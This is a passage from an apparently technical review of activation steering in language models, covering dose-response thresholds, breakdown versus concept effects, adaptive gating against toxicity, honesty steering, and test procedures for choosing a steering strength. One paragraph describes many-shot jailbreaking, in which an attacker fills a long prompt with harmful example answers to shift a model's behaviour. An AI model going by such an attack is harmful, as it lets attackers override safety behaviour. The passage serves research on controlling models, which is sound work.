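A worse exam score can mean that the concept influenced the answers or that the model broke down. As a clue for distinguishing the two, Yang and colleagues found that some weak doses improved scores on tasks unrelated to the steering, and that reversing the vector removed those gains or turned them into losses.

These gains do not contradict the theorem about cross-entropy, which assumes a model that already predicts the measured text perfectly, so that any change makes it worse. No model is perfect on an exam, so its score can also contain a part that rises or falls in proportion to α.

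Testing a vector at both signs separates its influence, which reverses with the sign, from the loss that steering causes in both directions. Suppose a model scores 60% without steering, 61% at α = 1 and 55% at α = −1. The influence is half the difference between the steered scores, or 3 points. The loss is the gap between their average, 58%, and the unsteered score, or 2 points. If the influence grows in proportion to the dose and the loss with its square, the model scores 58% at α = 2 and 46% at α = −2. The vector then helps at α = 1 and harms at α = 2 without any threshold. The separation is only approximate, because a concept can affect behaviour in the same direction at both signs, as when Qwen's AI disclaimers became rarer under both.

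A prompt that produces the same behaviour is another useful control, because expressing an irrelevant concept makes an answer less relevant even if the model works normally. In Yang and colleagues' English test on Gemma-2-2B, prompts raised the concept grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. RePS, a method that learns its vector from preferred answers, raised the concept grade by a similar 0.92 but lowered relevance by 0.48 and fluency by 0.17. Most of these losses under RePS therefore come from the method rather than from expressing the concept.

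Yang and colleagues also include vectors made from the usual training texts with the labels shuffled. These vectors have no consistent link to the concept, so any harm they share with the real vector is unlikely to come from the concept.

Aparin and Gaintseva held the concept fixed by keeping the activation's length and its angle to the concept's vector constant, and rotated only the remaining content. Perplexity rose the further they rotated it, and exam and task scores generally fell. Rotations towards the main directions of variation did the most damage, and random rotations did the least. Strong steering can therefore harm a model by displacing other information, whatever the concept is. Relatedly, Xu and colleagues propose that harm occurs because later layers decode activations less reliably the further they are from the region the model learned in training.

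The content of the mistakes can also help distinguish ignition from breakdown. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, its answers changed to their French counterparts. Breakdown might stop a model from producing "Hola", but it is very unlikely to produce the matching French answer to every question. A threshold shared across tasks is therefore better evidence for ignition if the new answers fit the concept than if the scores merely fall together.

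## What thresholds mean for choosing and controlling the strength

Anyone who steers a model in practice has to choose a strength before seeing the prompts. A steep dose-response curve makes this choice difficult, whatever causes the steepness. The answers to other practical questions, such as whether a test at one dose helps predict the effects of a higher one, depend on which of the three views is correct.

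### Small errors near the midpoint

In the earlier example, log-odds = −6 + 6α, so the probability of the behaviour is 50% at α = 1. If the strength is 0.1 too high, the log-odds rise by 0.6 and the probability becomes 65%. If it is 0.1 too low, the probability is 35%. Keeping the probability between 45% and 55% would require setting the strength to within about 0.03 of α = 1. Errors change the probability less further up the curve. At α = 1.5 the probability is 95%, and an error of 0.1 in either direction leaves it between 92% and 97%.

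Turning a behaviour fully on is therefore easier than holding it halfway, but the higher dose has more side effects, and some uses need an intermediate effect. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to match a country's average position on two cultural scales, so overshooting is as wrong as undershooting. Because one fixed coefficient for every model and country risked both, the researchers computed a preliminary vector from 180 samples and used 120 others to find the coefficient that brought the model closest to the country's position.

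On the first view, a precise enough dose can hold a single prompt at 50%. If concepts ignite, adjusting the dose near the threshold changes how many prompts or trials ignite, but not how strongly each one responds. With error correction, whether a dose can hold a prompt at 50% depends on how sharp the border of the plateau is.

### A midpoint that moves with the context

A precisely chosen steering strength can still fail because the preceding text shifts the midpoint. In the belief model, examples in the prompt add to the log-odds. Suppose a developer steers away from an unwanted persona at α = −0.5. In the example above, this lowers the persona's log-odds to −9, a probability of 0.01%, so the persona is unlikely to appear in tests on short prompts. If N examples of the persona in the conversation add √N to the log-odds, its probability rises to 1.8% after 25 examples, 27% after 64 and 73%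 after 100.

Bigelow and colleagues warn of such sudden changes and suggest predicting where they occur. One use for these predictions is in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers. Under all three views, the context can move the threshold, but only the additive law predicts how far.

Steering can also be easier in one direction than the other. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which applies steering to storytelling, it was easy to make a calm passage stormy but harder to calm a stormy one. We would expect this if the existing text adds to the log-odds of similar text, though the vector itself may also work better in one direction.

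Repetition can also build up over long conversations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a test on Qwen3-8B with five concepts, in which the settings were chosen on the first reply and the conversation then continued for 20 turns. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With the paper's own method, which removes from the vector whatever the target concept shares with other concepts, the share fell only from 93% to 80%, compared with 91% to 71% for a system prompt. Improving the vector can therefore help at least as much as adjusting the dose.

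*Model vs. User* (2026) reports a similar contrast for steering towards particular values. Prompted models stayed fluent but drifted back to the values they favoured by default, while activation steering in some directions ended in loops. Adjusting the strength during the conversation only delayed these failures, and averages over the whole conversation could hide them.

Steering can keep working through a long answer. In the *VERS* experiments, steering at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer removed 99% to 100% of detected expressions of doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Repetition also fell over the course of the answer. Steering so few tokens may have prevented the loops, but the task and the model also differed from those in the conversation studies.

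### One dose for many prompts

Thresholds also vary between prompts at the start of a conversation. In the table's illustrative example, the strength at which the effect appears has a mean of 1.0 across prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the strength at which the text breaks down has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The example treats the two thresholds as independent and normally distributed.

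| Strength | Prompts that show the effect | Prompts with broken text | Prompts with the effect and intact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 2% | 73% |
| 1.33 | 86% | 9% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 31% | 66% |
| 1.7 | 99% | 69% | 31% |

Steering takes effect on 95% of prompts at a strength of about 1.5, but at that strength the text also breaks down on about 30% of prompts. The best single strength, about 1.33, steers 79% of prompts without breaking down the text. It fails on the other one in five even though the average threshold for breakdown is 0.6 above the average threshold for steering.

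Choosing the best dose for each prompt could raise the success rate from 79% to 95%, because on 95% of prompts the effect appears at a lower dose than the one that makes the text break down. The advantage is larger if prompts that need a higher dose also tolerate one. If the two thresholds are perfectly correlated, the best single dose works on 78% of prompts, but almost every prompt has some dose that works.

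This calculation holds under all three views. On the first, a prompt's threshold is the strength at which the behaviour reaches a chosen probability. On the other two, it may be a strength at which the model's behaviour actually switches.

### How much prompts differ

The example is optimistic because every prompt in it responds in the intended direction. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering varied widely between behaviours. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?*, many of the behaviours they tested didn't respond at any layer or strength, and some moved in the opposite direction.

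Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied how the effect of steering varies between individual questions, using the same model and question sets as Braun's thesis. At a multiplier of 1, steering shifted the log-odds in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, so better wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

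These figures include every shift in the wrong direction, even a tiny one. But if the log-odds fall linearly with dose, a stronger dose makes the result worse. If a third of the prompts in the example never responded as intended, the best single dose would work on only about 53% of all prompts.

Rewording a prompt can also change the result. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu et al., 2026) fixed one dose for each method and then altered the prompts. On questions about hallucination, contrastive activation addition raised the average probability of the target answer in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role description lowered it to 0.67, and a different template lowered it to 0.72. On questions about refusal, the same changes raised it slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80 with the role description and 0.79 with the template.

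When Ding and colleagues encoded the questions in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, the probability fell to about 0.5 for every model and method in their main comparison. Guessing between two options would give the same result, so the models may not have understood the questions. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same altered prompts would show how much of the loss comes from steering itself.

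### Choosing a single dose

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the highest strength before the text clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take almost all the probability. They then suggest searching below that limit for the strength that expresses the concept most without exceeding a set loss of quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

The strength the procedure allows depends heavily on the budget. In the vocabulary of "the", "glad" and "ecstatic", a budget of 0.1 allows a strength of 1, at which the joy words have a probability of 15%. A budget of 0.93 allows a strength of 2, which raises that probability to 65%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't report how much the procedure improves results. The procedure narrows the search but still gives every prompt the same strength, and the average loss can stay within the budget even when a minority of answers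 are broken.

When several doses score almost equally well, Ding and colleagues prefer one from a stable stretch of the curve to one at an isolated peak. This makes sense under every view, because the context can shift the curve after the developer has set the dose.

Scaling the dose to the activation's length makes doses more comparable between models, as the refusal curves showed, but can't correct for different starting log-odds. Two prompts with equally long activations still need different doses if the behaviour is much rarer on one of them.

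### Letting the dose depend on the activation

Most steering methods add the same amount to every prompt and token, while adaptive methods adjust the strength to suit each one. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), prompting works somewhat like adaptive steering, since an instruction changes activations by different amounts at different tokens.

The simplest adaptive method is conditional steering, which turns steering on or off. CAST, a method by Lee and colleagues, adds the steering vector only if the model's activation is similar enough to a reference direction. The dose therefore has its own threshold, and near it a small error in the similarity can determine whether the model gets the full dose or none.

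Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off decision with a gate between 0 and 1. To reduce toxic text, they trained a simple classifier for each steered layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. For each token, the classifier estimates the probability h that the activation belongs to the toxic group. With additive steering, the activation t becomes

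t + h·λ·v,

where λ is the overall strength. A token that looks toxic receives almost the full dose, and a neutral one almost nothing.

The table shows the share of toxic completions for each method at the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. LinEAS is a trained method that rescales and shifts activations in many layers.

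| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition, uniform strength | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Contrastive activation addition, gated | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, uniform strength | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS, gated | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested a third steering method. Across all three methods and models, the gate removed between 18% and 65% of the toxicity that remained with a uniform strength. CAST did better than uniform contrastive activation addition in the two Qwen models but much worse in Gemma, so conditional steering isn't always an improvement.

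A gate of 0.1 reduces the dose to a tenth. On the first view, the token receives about a tenth of the shift in log-odds and, at small doses, about a hundredth of the harm. If later layers cancel small additions, or if concepts switch on only above a threshold, the reduced dose does almost nothing. That protects neutral text even better, but the dose might also be too small to affect a borderline token with a gate of 0.5.

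The classifier can also misclassify prompts unlike its training examples. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that limits this problem with two factors. One factor weakens steering when the activation already points in the desired direction. The other weakens it when the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the vector, and switches it off if the prompt is too different.

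### Steering to a target

Herbster and colleagues fix the activation's target position along the steering direction instead of the amount to add. They use a classifier to find the boundary between aligned and misaligned activations. Their method, steering to a target projection, leaves a token's activation unchanged if it is on the aligned side and otherwise moves it to a fixed target on that side.

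Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 2.5. A token at −1 is moved up by 3.5, a token at −0.1 is moved up by 2.6, and a token at 0.1 is left unchanged. Every misaligned token ends at 2.5, but this creates a jump at the boundary. A second method reflects each misaligned token across the boundary. The token at −1 moves to 1 and the token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, so tokens near the boundary hardly change.

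The jump may explain why steering to a target reduced general ability when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, while reflection preserved it best. They found that activations from neutral text lay below or near the boundary, so steering to a target treated some of them as misaligned. Reflection makes only small corrections there.

All three methods, including a fixed addition, restored honesty and compassion to a similar degree. The two adaptive methods improved on the fixed addition mainly by causing fewer side effects and less repetition. On MASK, a benchmark for honesty, steering to a target raised the score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. But the researchers give no MASK result for a fixed addition, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting the dose.

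They also found that a fixed addition stopped working well after small changes in layer or coefficient, while the adaptive methods worked over a wider range. Part of this advantage may come from how the coefficient is defined. When steering to a target, the coefficient sets how many standard deviations the target lies beyond the average aligned activation. If that average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 moves the target from 2.5 to 2.75. The addition to the token at −1 then grows from 3.5 to 3.75, or about 7%, whereas the same change in coefficient makes a fixed addition 50% larger.

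### Fewer tokens instead of a lower dose

Steering fewer tokens can also limit side effects. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only one or five tokens with several policies that reduced or adapted the strength during the answer. Steering one token generally preserved more ability, and steering five gave stronger control. Some of the other policies gave even stronger control, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

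A higher dose at one token can partly replace lower doses at several. Zhu and Zhu derive the equivalent dose for a single attention head. If the head attends equally to five steered tokens, steering only one of them requires five times the strength for the same effect. This calculation assumes that the effects add up. If each token has its own threshold, five doses below it may do nothing, while one dose five times as strong has the full effect.

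### Testing around the chosen dose

Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts at a steering strength of α = 1 and finds no harmful answers. With 95% confidence, the rate of harmful answers at that strength is below 1%. If the log-odds of harm rise by 6 per unit of strength, a rate of 1% at α = 1 would rise to 1.8% at α = 1.1 and 3.2% at α = 1.2. But if the model switches to harmful behaviour at α = 1.05, the rate could be close to 100% at α = 1.1, even though the test at α = 1 would give the same result.

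A clean result at one dose is therefore weak evidence about a slightly higher dose unless the developer knows how the curve behaves between them. Under the first view, the developer can extrapolate, but only with a measured slope and only while the log-odds stay close to a straight line.

A test procedure that works under all three views could have five steps.

1. Check the vector before searching for a dose, by comparing versions extracted from different parts of the training data.

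2. Start with widely spaced doses from zero to beyond breakdown, then test the midpoint of every interval in which a measure changes. Three rounds of halving reduce a step of 0.1 to 0.0125. Intervals without a visible change need some extra doses as well, because an effect can rise and fall again within one. Zhu and Zhu's grid of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 is enough to compare methods but could easily miss a threshold.

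3. Record a curve for every prompt. The report should state how many prompts show no effect, the intended effect, the opposite effect or broken text at each dose, because an average can hide all four groups.

4. Choose the dose on one set of prompts, then test side effects on another, both at that dose and above it. The tests should include reworded prompts and long conversations, with a separate score for the last turn. On the first view, the slope also shows how far above the chosen dose to test. If the slope is 6 and the context can add 3 to the log-odds of a side effect, the context has the same effect as raising the strength by 0.5.

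5. Repeat the sweep with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and positions. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, the researchers used ten random vectors at every coefficient. They chose the dose at which the real vector's effect differed most from the random average.

The random vectors also help the developer decide how to handle a side effect. If they cause it too, a lower dose or fewer steered tokens should help. If only the real vector causes it, the developer can look for a dose that produces the intended effect and keeps the side effect small. Such a dose may exist on the first view. But if both effects depend on the same concept igniting, the developer needs a different vector or a gate that restricts where steering applies.
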